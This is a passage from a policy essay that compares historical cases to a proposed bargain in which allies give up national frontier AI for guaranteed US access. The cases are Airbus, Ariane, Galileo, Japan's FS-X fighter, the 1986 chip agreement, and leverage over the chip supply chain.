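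In the worked example, the ally could credibly threaten to leave after losing access only if trying to build its own frontier model were worth more than the 8 it gets from protection, which requires a chance of success above about 47%. A state with close to an even chance of success has given up rather little. To accept the guarantor's promise safely, the ally therefore needs largely the same capability that the guarantor wants it to abandon.

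A staged agreement requires little of the guarantor, but it mostly secures a pause that the ally can end. That might be enough for some purposes, such as slowing a race during a dangerous year or two. A large lead would undermine the agreement, because the ally would fall further behind the frontier even while both sides kept their word. Even an ally that kept 300 engineers working on smaller models would find it harder to restart frontier development each year.

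### Mutual dependence

The remaining way to make a promise of access more reliable is for the guarantor to need something from the ally. New Zealand kept most of its place in Five Eyes after its quarrel with Washington because both sides used the intelligence, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment could in principle give their governments leverage over AI. Leicht considers this approach the best available and recommends access agreements and American investment that ties the two economies together. The drawback for the guarantor is that an ally can also use the leverage in other disputes, such as one over tariffs.

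The June order suggests that dependence on an ally restrains a government only if the people making the decision think about it. Britain hosts American bases and helps test American models, but it was still refused access. Lutnick's department made the decision without a review by the other departments. A standing duty to consult the State Department and the Pentagon before suspending an ally's access would be an improvement, and it would have delayed the order by a few days at most.

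Leicht doubts that any of this can bind the present administration, which he thinks acts on immediate domestic concerns. He argues that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage, a reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own, whatever it takes. Yet he expects that Britain, Japan and South Korea would not reliably join a coalition to build it, in part because they need American security guarantees, which Washington could threaten if they tried. He would start the coalition with the European Union, Canada and Australia.

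## Why Europe built Airbus, Ariane and Galileo while under US protection

Leicht's coalition would ask European governments to pay for something that American companies already sell. These governments have done this before. While American troops and nuclear weapons protected them, they built Airbus airliners to compete with Boeing, the Ariane rocket to compete with NASA, and the Galileo navigation system to compete with GPS. Germany joined Airbus and Ariane as West Germany, in the years when it was giving up nuclear weapons, and Galileo after reunification.

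The United States offered each technology on different terms. Any European airline could buy a Boeing, NASA attached conditions to its launches, and GPS was free but the US military controlled it. Comparing the three cases gives some idea of whether better terms would have kept Europe from building its own alternatives.

### Airbus

In the 1960s American manufacturers dominated the airliner market outside the communist countries. European firms made good aircraft but sold too few of each to recover the development costs. In September 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to jointly develop a wide-body airliner, the A300. They wanted to keep an industry, with its engineers and exports, that they otherwise expected to lose, and were not responding to any American refusal.

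Britain withdrew from the Airbus project in April 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell, though the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on to build the wings. France and West Germany signed a new agreement the next month. Franz Josef Strauss, who as defence minister had discussed joint nuclear weapons with France and Italy, chaired the Airbus supervisory board from 1970 until he died in 1988.

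The governments paid mainly through launch aid, a loan towards developing a new model. The company repays it through a levy on each aircraft sold, so if the model fails, the taxpayer bears much of the loss. The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold poorly until Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, borrowed four and then ordered 23 in 1978. A 1990 study for the US Commerce Department estimated total government support at $13.5 billion, or about $26 billion with interest at commercial rates. Airbus first won more orders than Boeing in 1999, thirty years after the Franco-German agreement. In 2024 it delivered 766 airliners and Boeing 348, though Boeing's quality problems and a strike explain part of the gap.

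Economists disagree about how much the world gained from Airbus. *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (Neven and Seabright, 1995) simulated the market with and without Airbus and found that Europe probably gained overall, mostly because Airbus took profits from American manufacturers. Airlines and passengers gained much less, because with more competitors each one builds fewer aircraft and has higher unit costs. Irwin and Pavcnik (2004) estimated that a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe to limit subsidies raised aircraft prices by about 3%, which suggests that the subsidies had helped airlines at taxpayers' expense.

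If Neven and Seabright are right, most of Europe's benefit from Airbus went to producers, and Europe could not have got that by buying cheaper Boeings. So a better American offer would have had to include a share of the industry.

Airbus still depends on American suppliers. The first A300s flew with General Electric engines, and many A320s use engines from a joint venture between General Electric and the French company Snecma. In 1972 the US government refused to let General Electric share the core of that engine, which came from a bomber programme. It agreed after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou met in Iceland in 1973, on the condition that the core still be made in the United States. American parts also let the US government restrict who can buy the aircraft. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it revoked Airbus's licences to sell there, and Iran Air received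 only three of the 100 aircraft it had ordered.

### Symphonie and Ariane

France and West Germany began developing two communications satellites, called Symphonie, in 1967, but they had no reliable rocket to launch them. Since 1965, the United States had had a policy of not helping other countries build satellites that might compete with Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the world's commercial satellite links. An American company, Comsat, initially held 61% of Intelsat's investment shares, which gave it a veto. In 1968 the Symphonie directors asked NASA for two launches. NASA agreed to provide them for a fee if both sides accepted that the satellites were experimental. The directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch a commercial version.

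In 1969 the United States made Europe an offer that resembles the proposed AI bargain more closely than any nuclear case does. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, invited Europeans to help develop the vehicles that would follow the Apollo moon landings, including the Space Shuttle. He hoped they would drop their "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" rocket programme and spend the money on joint projects. Europe would pay at least 10% of the shuttle's development cost, or about $1 billion over ten years, roughly what it expected to spend on its own launcher. In return, the United States would sell it launches. In September 1970, American negotiators confirmed that these launches could carry commercial satellites that competed with American interests.

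The offer soon got worse. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that it would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it, which the Europeans took to mean a two-thirds majority against. In February 1971 it wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe needed 26 votes under the first letter and 52 under the second. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the change. Clay Whitehead, who ran telecommunications policy in the White House, complained that the plan would give away American know-how for ten cents on the dollar. NASA's acting head warned that the new voting rule would "effectively kill" European participation.

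In September 1971 the United States stopped requiring Europe to join the shuttle programme in return for launches, but it kept the condition tied to the Intelsat vote. President Nixon publicly announced a similar policy in October 1972. The offer meant to keep Europe from building its own rockets had failed partly because American companies opposed what it would require of them. A guarantor that offered allies a share in frontier AI would face the same opposition from its own developers.

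Europe's own rocket, Europa, had meanwhile failed on its last launch, in November 1971. Two months later Nixon promised cheap weekly shuttle flights, which ended hopes for a successor, according to *Thirty-five years of Ariane*, a history by the European Space Agency. In December 1972 France proposed a simpler rocket and offered to lead the work, bear the development risk and pay most of the cost if its partners covered 40%. Ministers of ten countries met in Brussels on 31 July 1973 and agreed at dawn the next day to build what became Ariane. France got its rocket, West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite.

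American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. The launch agreement, signed in June 1974, confirmed that the satellites were experimental and bound France and West Germany to follow Intelsat's decisions if they wanted regular service. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* describes this as a ban on all commercial use. The project's managers saw the restriction as protectionism, because Symphonie's method of keeping steady allowed it to carry large solar panels, and American firms had not yet used that method in communications satellites.

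ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1 and the start of a fabulous* gives these terms as the reason for building the rocket. Ministers approved Ariane almost a year before the launch agreement, but NASA's answer of 1968 and Nixon's policy of 1972 had already shown what the terms would be. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, thought France could never have won approval for Ariane if the Americans had sold the two launches without conditions. He had supported the programme, but his account is plausible because Britain and West Germany were reluctant and France needed an argument to persuade them.

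Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, and by the 1990s it had most of the world's commercial launch market. European engineers chose a conventional design they knew they could build. They were also lucky that the shuttle never achieved weekly flights and that the United States stopped using it for commercial satellites after the Challenger disaster of 1986.

That lead did not last. SpaceX's reusable rockets made launches much cheaper, and Ariane 6, the current European rocket, first flew in 2024, about four years late. A turbopump fault has limited Ariane 6 to six flights in 2026, according to SatNews' *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (2026). Five decades after Symphonie, Europe still relies on an American company for most launches. Grzegorz Brona, who heads the Polish satellite maker Creotech, estimates that SpaceX now carries about 95% of Europe's satellites (Euronews'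 *‘SpaceX is a gatekeeper’* (2026)).

### Galileo

Although GPS is free to use, Galileo's supporters objected to American control of it. Until May 2000 the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it could still deny the signal in a war zone. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate civilian system, Galileo, with an additional encrypted signal for governments.

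In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo's encrypted signal. It would share frequencies with a new American military signal, so American forces could not jam it without jamming their own. According to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*, Wolfowitz argued that it was in NATO's interest to keep the two signals on separate frequencies. He asked the defence ministers to raise the issue with their transport ministers, who were about to decide on Galileo. The transport ministers met days later and failed to agree.

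The letter also gave Galileo's supporters an argument. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo and other space projects Europeans risked "vassal status" (The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*). In a reply reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly on secure navigation, and claimed that Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years if it abandoned the project. American military protection also did not guarantee allies a fair price from American companies. The Commission complained that one company would sell the chips that decode the military signal only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price, and that the Pentagon had said it could not intervene in industrial policy.

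In March 2002 the transport ministers approved the money. The Commission had been pushing for a decision anyway, partly because Europe would lose its reserved frequencies if it did not launch a satellite by February 2006, so the approval does not prove that the letter backfired. Europe launched a satellite on a Russian rocket seven weeks before the deadline.

The United States kept pressing allied governments one by one. An American cable published by Scoop describes a July 2003 visit to the Italian foreign ministry about the overlapping signals. In June 2004 the United States and the EU agreed that Europe would change its signals so that American forces could jam Galileo's secure service locally without harming their own. Both sides also agreed to adopt a common civilian signal that lets one receiver use both systems. Washington had used the alliance to change Galileo's design, but not to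 stop the project. An ally asked to forgo frontier AI might similarly refuse but agree to security rules for its models.

Galileo was expensive and late. The Commission had planned to start operations in 2008 at a cost of €3.4 billion, but the private consortium that was supposed to pay most of the deployment cost fell apart in 2007, and the EU paid instead. Services began in December 2016, and spending had reached about €10 billion by 2020. *Galileo satellites ride Ariane 6 to boost Europe navigation resilience* (Schreiber, 2026) reports that a suitable receiver can now find its horizontal position to within 20 centimetres. But after Ariane 5 retired and Russia withdrew its rockets, the EU could not launch the satellites alone, and it paid SpaceX to launch four of them in 2024.

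Britain's experience shows that a joint European project can create a new dependence. British companies had built Galileo's navigation payloads and worked on its secure signal. When Britain decided to leave the EU, the Commission excluded those companies from secure work, under rules that Britain had supported as a member. British forces also lost their automatic right to the secure signal. The government set aside £92 million in 2018 to study a British system, which would have cost billions. It dropped the idea in 2020, and British forces went on using American GPS.

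### What protection could buy

The table shows how the American terms differed and how much independence each project gave Europe.

| Project | American alternative | American terms | Time from agreement to first use | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Boeing and other airliners | Open sale | 5 years (1969–74) | American engines and parts |
| Ariane | NASA launches | Commercial use only with Intelsat's approval | 6 years (1973–79) | SpaceX for most launches today |
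| Galileo | GPS | Free, under US military control | 14 years (2002–16) | Signal design agreed with Washington, some SpaceX launches |

Restrictive US terms seem to have helped Ariane most and Galileo somewhat, by persuading governments that had doubted the projects were worth the cost. If the United States had offered unconditional launches in 1970, Europe might well not have built its own rocket. The terms played almost no part in the decision to build Airbus, because a government that wanted aircraft factories would not have settled for Boeings at any price.

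American protection brought the United States some commercial benefits. In the 1960s West Germany bought American weapons to offset the cost of keeping American troops there. But the United States mostly fought Airbus with trade complaints, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed it to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of Airbus subsidies. The United States does not seem to have threatened to withdraw its troops over an airliner or a rocket, and such a threat would have been hard to believe. Washington had reason to risk weakening the alliance to prevent a German bomb, but not to keep Germany out of a rocket project.

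Reliance on protection may still have affected how much each country wanted independence. West Germany, which needed American forces most, stopped backing a European rocket after Europa failed and preferred to work with NASA. Britain had argued for buying American rockets since 1966. France, which had left NATO's military command, supported a European rocket throughout. It did not need its partners to be as keen, because it paid most of the cost and let them have projects they wanted more. An American offer on AI would face the same difficulty in Europe, since one determined government can revive a project that the others would have given up.

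Airbus, Ariane and Galileo make independence look easier than it is, because they are the projects that survived. In 1964 the United States refused to let France buy powerful computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory. Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. Its main company, CII, received large subsidies and government orders but never caught up with IBM, and in 1976 it merged with the American firm Honeywell's French subsidiary. Computers changed faster than airliners, so CII had to catch up again with each new generation.

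### After the curbs of June 2026

After the American order shut off Anthropic's newest models, European politicians made the same arguments again. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister who is running for president, urged Europe to avoid "vassalisation", much as Chirac had in 2001. He proposed a law to favour European technology in public purchasing and priority access to low-carbon electricity for European companies. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI* relays both comments from a Politico report. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the Commission to explore bringing Anthropic's headquarters to Europe. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence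 as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* dismisses the idea as unrealistic.

Researchers were more divided. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models that compete with Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

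By December, European countries had agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The public-private venture has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That would be less than 13 months after the curbs, which is fast compared with Galileo. But €1 billion is only about 0.2% of the $500 billion that Leicht guesses a coalition would need over four years.

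The Commission also wants a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund with a target of €50 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *EU earmarks close to $55 billion for AI, quantum with new fund*. The fund would also invest in quantum computing and other technologies, but even if all of it went to AI, it would cover only about 11% of Leicht's figure. It has no fixed budget yet, and the Commission hopes to have it running in 2028 (CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum to Close Gap*). The June curbs can explain at most part of this, since the Commission had published its plans for technological sovereignty a week earlier.

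AI models go out of date much faster than aerospace products. Airbus built A300s for more than thirty years, and a Galileo satellite should work for over a decade. Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos ready three months after the June release. A government that paid for one competitive model would have to pay for another almost immediately, and each model has tended to cost more than the last. An AI company that took thirty years to catch up, as Airbus did, would need subsidies for dozens of models before it overtook its rivals.

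Staying a little behind the frontier, on the other hand, is much cheaper in AI than in aerospace. Motif reportedly spent roughly $15 million on computing for its model, far too little to build a usable airliner. For a government that mainly fears another cut-off, a slightly older model may be enough, just as Galileo is useful even to people whose phones also receive GPS. It would help less with exports or with defence against the newest hacking tools.

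Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, seems to want Europe to find an opening like the one Ariane found. His plan focuses on sectors such as health, advanced manufacturing, robotics and farming, where European industry has expertise and data, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are un nou plan de acțiune pentru a alimenta economia europeană*. The plan also aims to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. When he presented it at the end of November, Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)). That period would end between late 2027 and mid-2028, about when the equity fund would make its first investments.

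## Using the alliance to press Japan on fighters and chips

Europe built Airbus and Galileo despite American objections. In the 1980s the United States pressed Japan much harder over fighter aircraft and chips. Japan depended on American forces for its defence and on American customers for a large part of its exports, and it had no neighbours ready to share the cost of a rival project. If a protector can use an ally's dependence to limit its technology, the United States should have been able to do so with Japan.

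### Japan's plan for its own fighter

Japanese companies had built American fighters under licence for decades, making a larger share of each new type themselves. In 1989 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described this history and cited the State Department's view that if Washington had refused to license the F-15, Japan would have built a less capable aircraft from another source.

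By 1985 Japan wanted to design its own fighter, the FS-X, to replace an ageing domestic attack aircraft. The Japan Defense Agency's research institute announced that Japan could develop everything except the engine for about $1 billion, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990). Two American manufacturers, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, asked the US government to intervene. They expected fewer foreign sales in the coming decades and did not want Japan to become a competitor.

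The Pentagon had other reasons to object. It thought a Japanese fighter would cost more and do less than an American one, might not work well alongside American aircraft, and would give Japan the industry for a more independent security policy. Even so, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his aides at first refused to link the fighter to trade, because they feared that open pressure would damage the alliance. Instead, they offered Japan data on the cost and performance of American aircraft. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a RAND history sponsored by the US Air Force, quotes the Pentagon's Japan specialist, James Auer, on this approach: "we are going to pressure you by not pressuring you."

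### The pressure of 1987

The data did not persuade the Japanese engineers. In December 1986 they presented their plans in Washington, where American experts told them they had understated the development cost by a factor of two or three. Both sides left the meeting more certain of their own positions.

American officials then began to bring up trade. In January 1987 Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, warned his Japanese counterparts that some members of Congress meant to tie security to the trade deficit. As a concession, he said a Japanese company could lead a joint project based on an American fighter. In March Senator John Danforth of Missouri, where both manufacturers were headquartered, said Japan had no excuse for building the aircraft alone when it had a $60 billion trade surplus with the United States.

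Two other quarrels made things worse for Tokyo. On 17 April the United States put tariffs on Japanese electronics in the chip dispute. In May Americans learned that Toshiba Machine had secretly exported computer-controlled milling equipment to the Soviet Union, which could use it to make quieter submarine propellers. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to punish Toshiba.

In June Armitage warned that Japan's failure to follow the American lead on the fighter would mark a fundamental reordering of the alliance. Japan's defence chief proposed that the two countries design a new aircraft together, but Weinberger refused. In August Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone indicated that Japan would probably agree to modify an American fighter, and said stable security ties should come first. Two months later Japan chose the F-16.

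### The bargain and its revision

The two governments signed a memorandum on 29 November 1988. Japan would lead the development and pay for all of it, with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as the main contractor. American companies would get 40% of the development work. The United States would receive, for free, any technology that Japan derived from the F-16, an arrangement that negotiators called flowback. It could also buy technology that Japan had developed alone, such as the radar. The American side was ready to abandon the deal unless General Dynamics made some of the wings, which Japan planned to build from composites (plastics reinforced with carbon fibre).

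Congress attacked the agreement early in 1989 as a gift of American technology to an economic rival. A new law required the Pentagon to consult the Commerce Department, but it had given the department only a cursory briefing before signing. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review, and in March decided to proceed only if Japan accepted what his officials called clarifications. Letters exchanged on 28 April promised American companies about 40% of production as well.

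The United States also restricted access to source code, the version of a program that people can read, because it can reveal how the programmers solved a problem. It agreed to supply a sanitised version of the code for the computer that coordinates the weapons and sensors. It withheld the code for the flight-control computer, which keeps the aircraft stable, because the technology could also help Japan build airliners.

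Lorell writes that some Japanese officials and politicians saw these new demands as bordering on treachery, because Japan had already given up a national design, promised away nearly half the work, and signed an agreement. Congress then passed a resolution with further conditions. Bush vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

### What each side got from the fighter

Once Japan's engineers realized they had to work with the Americans, they tried to change the F-16 as much as possible. They gave it their own radar, electronic warfare system and mission computer, a longer fuselage, and a wing about 25% larger. The Pentagon had mainly wanted to stop Japan from designing its own fighter, and assumed that the more experienced American companies would control the project anyway. Japan ended up with a virtually all-new fighter that only broadly resembled the F-16, according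 to Lorell (1995), in *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment*.

The U.S. decision to withhold the F-16's flight-control code backfired. Japan wrote its own, and GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) lists that software among the items the United States later agreed to classify as Japanese technology. American companies would therefore have to license it, whereas they would have received Japan's improvements to the F-16 software for free.

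The United States received about 40,000 technical documents, but American companies made little use of them. The Air Force and its contractors came to see the wing and radar, which they had wanted most, as too expensive to produce. Lockheed Martin, which had bought General Dynamics' fighter business, did apply some of the tooling methods to the programme that led to the F-35. The two governments also argued for years over whether Japan had derived particular items from the F-16, and Japan withheld those items during the dispute.

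American companies received about $1.2 billion for development work and expected another $4.1 billion from production. But their 40% share was hard to measure because it shifted whenever the yen moved against the dollar. For production, the governments fixed an exchange rate and listed the parts that American companies would make. GAO complained that nobody would then check whether the companies actually received 40%.

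Japan paid heavily for the project. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992) found that the development cost had already risen about 70% above the 1987 estimate of $1.1 billion. Judging by the American share, it finally reached around $3 billion, partly because the yen had risen. By 1997 the whole programme was expected to cost about $14 billion, including 130 aircraft at an average of $80 million each. Japan cut the order and by 2011 had received 94 production aircraft, now called the F-2.

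The American cost warnings were roughly right, but it is hard to say whether an all-Japanese fighter would have cost more than the F-2. Japan blamed the Americans for some of the rise in cost, and the quarrels and many modifications added to it. The F-2 gave Japan much less practice in designing fighters than a series of national projects would have. Still, it taught Japanese engineers to make an aircraft's systems work together, a skill that the Pentagon had wanted them to learn from American companies only under supervision.

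### The chip agreement

In 1975 American companies that sold chips to other companies had the whole US market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. By 1986 they had 5%, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade. American manufacturers accused Japanese ones of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price, and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan.

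In the 1986 agreement, Japan promised to end dumping in all world markets and to help foreign companies win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, ranks the agreement among the most controversial trade measures of the decade. The 20% figure was in a confidential side letter, and Tokyo maintained that it had only acknowledged an American hope.

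On 27 March 1987 President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports because Japan had not kept the semiconductor agreement. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) calls this the first such action against Japan since World War II. The goods were worth only about half a percent of the trade surplus Danforth complained about, so the tariffs mattered mainly as a warning. Washington lifted some of them later that year and the rest in 1991.

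The Japanese company Fujitsu was also trying to buy 80% of Fairchild, a pioneer of the American chip industry. The Commerce and Defense departments objected, partly because they feared depending on Japan for chips the military needed. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 without the government formally blocking the sale. Fairchild already belonged to a French company, Schlumberger, so the objection was to Japanese ownership in particular. An American rival, National Semiconductor, bought Fairchild later that year, apparently for much less than Fujitsu had offered. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to stop foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

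When the two governments renewed the chip agreement in 1991, they kept the 20% target but dropped the rules against dumping because American computer makers objected to the higher chip prices, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Bartl argued in *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that by then sanctions would have done little to make Japan comply. Foreign companies reached a 20% share of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, about double their share a decade earlier.

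### Did the agreement cause Japan's decline?

Japan's chip industry did not shrink straight away. In 1989 it held 51% of the world market and American companies 35%, according to the Heritage Foundation, another American think tank. By 2019 Japan's share had fallen to about 10%. Japan's last large DRAM maker went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it.

Some economists think the agreement initially helped the Japanese companies it targeted. It set a minimum price based on each maker's costs. But chips become much cheaper to make as a factory gains experience, so a company often prices its first chips below what they cost to make at the time. If the first chips cost $10 each and later ones $2, a company that expects to sell millions might sensibly charge $5 from the start, which would count as dumping under the agreement.

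Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the minimum price hurt American industry more than Japanese industry because it ignored this learning. Higher prices gave extra profits to the makers of memory, about 90% of which were Japanese. The minimum did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also paid less for chips than their American rivals.

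Laura Tyson, who later advised President Clinton, defended at least part of the agreement, arguing in *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992) that its market-share target had helped foreign companies sell in Japan. In a 2021 review, Japan's economy ministry listed trade friction with the United States among the causes of the Japanese chip industry's decline. It also blamed Japanese companies for keeping chip design and manufacturing together when successful American and Taiwanese companies had separated them, and for cutting investment after the economic slump of the 1990s.

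The minimum price did not apply to South Korea's Samsung, which was new to the memory market and gained from every price increase. Samsung kept investing through the Japanese slump and became the largest maker of DRAM in the early 1990s. The agreement therefore probably sped up Japan's decline by helping a competitor, though Samsung invested so heavily that it would have been a threat anyway. American companies recovered mostly in processors, which the minimum price on memory did little to help.

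### How much the alliance mattered

American officials had several ways to press Japan. Tariffs threatened its exporters, and the bills against Toshiba threatened to shut one of its best-known companies out of the American market. Japan also needed American technical data for the F-16 and a foreign engine for any fighter, though European companies were offering engines too. The alliance added to this pressure, but officials rarely threatened it openly. The clearest threat in Lorell's account is Armitage's warning about a reordered alliance, and even then he did not mention withdrawing troops.

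Nakasone's statement that security ties should come first is good evidence that American protection mattered, though a prime minister would rather tell voters he gave way for the alliance than that he gave way to Congress. Lorell attributes the collapse of Japanese resistance mainly to the trade disputes and anger in Congress.

Other countries' fighter programs provide a rough comparison. In mid-1987 Pentagon officials saw a chance to end or weaken several of them at once by offering improved American aircraft as a cheaper alternative.

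| Fighter | Country | Who paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | Britain, West Germany, Italy, Spain | The partners | They built it |
| Rafale | France | France | France built it |
| Gripen | Sweden, not a US ally | Sweden | Sweden built it |
| Lavi | Israel | Largely American aid | Israel cancelled it in August 1987 |
| FS-X | Japan | Japan | Japan based it on the F-16 |

Israel gave up its fighter because the United States was paying for much of it. West Germany relied on American protection at least as much as Japan did, yet it helped build the Eurofighter with three partners. Japan had no such partners and ran a huge trade surplus. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon mostly tried to sell aircraft to the Europeans and put far more political pressure on Japan. But it suggests that protection gave Washington influence over a fighter only when it was combined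 with money or trade.

### Britain and Italy

Many Japanese resented the disputes. In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara and the Sony chairman Akio Morita published *The Japan That Can Say No*, which urged Japan to use its lead in technology to resist American demands. Japanese governments still kept buying American fighters, and in 2011 chose the F-35. Japan had first wanted the F-22, but American law barred its export.

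On 9 December 2022 Japan agreed with Britain and Italy to develop a fighter by 2035 to replace its F-2, under the Global Combat Air Programme. The Diplomat (2022) describes it as extremely rare for Japan to choose a partner other than the United States for a major defence project. Japan had considered an American proposal, but it wanted the freedom to modify and upgrade the aircraft at home.

The FS-X quarrel was probably only part of the reason Japan chose to develop its next fighter with Britain and Italy. Those countries also needed a new fighter, and the three could share the cost. The Pentagon publicly supported the decision, and Japan continued to buy F-35s. But in 2024 Japan relaxed its arms export rules so that it could sell the new fighter abroad, and it is now helping to create the kind of competitor that American manufacturers feared in 1985.

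### What pressure could do to an ally's AI

If Washington pressed South Korea or Japan to drop its national AI model, the most likely result would be a joint model. The ally's engineers would start from an American model and replace as much of it as they could, as Mitsubishi did with the F-16. Washington would learn something about their work, and American companies would earn fees. But the ally would end up with more engineers who could train a frontier model, so Washington would get less of the restraint it wanted.

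The FS-X also shows how departments of the same government can undercut each other. The Pentagon gave Japan F-16 data to keep it from designing its own aircraft, while the Commerce Department withheld data, which gave Japan a reason to design more of the aircraft itself. A guarantor could easily repeat this with AI if one department promised access to models while another restricted it, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

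Chips are a closer match for AI than fighters are, because private companies sell chips and AI models to one another, whereas governments buy fighters. To enforce the 1986 agreement, Tokyo had to influence the prices and purchases of dozens of companies, and foreign companies took six years to reach a 20% share of Japan's market. An ally that agreed to forgo frontier AI would have similar trouble policing its own companies, which might move the work abroad. Companies in countries outside the agreement could also take their customers, as Samsung did with Japanese chipmakers. The most likely competitors in AI would be Chinese developers, whose open-weight models the ally's companies could download immediately.

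The Fairchild case suggests that Washington might refuse to give an ally a stake in an American developer as compensation. If it would not let a Japanese company buy a struggling chip maker from its French owner, it would probably be even more reluctant to let Japan buy a large stake in Anthropic or OpenAI.

Pressure did delay the FS-X, though. Development began in April 1990, almost five years after the Americans first objected. The delay made little difference to the balance between fighter fleets, which last for decades. In AI, a delay that long would cover several generations of models, so a guarantor that only wanted to keep its allies behind for a few years might think the resentment worth it. But it would have to act before the ally's companies could train a good model cheaply, and Motif's low costs suggest that South Korea may already be past that point.

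## Allied control of chip supply as bargaining power

In *The Japan That Can Say No*, Ishihara argued that American missiles depended on Japanese chips, and that Japan could upset the Cold War balance by selling the chips to Moscow instead. Japan never tried this. Today, American firms design the leading AI chips, but a few firms in allied or protected countries make nearly all of them, along with most of the memory they use and the machines that print the chips. An ally asked to forgo frontier AI could threaten to withhold what it supplies. West Germany had nothing comparable to withhold when Washington asked it to forgo nuclear weapons.

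### Where the chokepoints are

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train AI models but has no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, makes them. TSMC coats silicon wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and uses lithography machines to project the circuit pattern onto them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It sold 44 in 2024, at around $200 million or more each. TSMC then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

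A stage like this is a chokepoint, because so few firms control it that they or their governments could stop the whole chain. The table's HBM figure comes from Counterpoint Research's 2025 estimates, and its figure for all contract manufacturing comes from TrendForce's. The other figures are common industry estimates and are less exact.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share | American counterweight |
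|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | ASML makes the light source in San Diego |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90%, and 70% of all contract manufacturing | American tools and design software |
| Photoresist and the machines that apply it | JSR, Tokyo Electron and others (Japan) | 90% of each | A rival dry method from Lam Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 79% | Micron, which makes the rest |

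South Korea and Japan control chokepoints in the chip supply chain and are also funding their own AI models, so they could bargain over both chips and models. Britain and France could plausibly train a frontier model but control no comparable stage of chip production. The Netherlands controls the tightest chokepoint but has no leading AI developer. Its chip equipment maker ASML has, however, invested €1.7 billion in France's Mistral and owns about 11% of it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). France could not use ASML's machines as leverage on its own, because the Dutch government issues the export licences. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining power.

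### What nuclear allies could withhold

During the Cold War the United States had its own uranium enrichment plants, weapons laboratories and missiles. Its allies mainly contributed territory for bases, and Washington could often move a base. When France expelled American forces in 1966 and 1967, the troops and NATO's headquarters moved to neighbouring countries.

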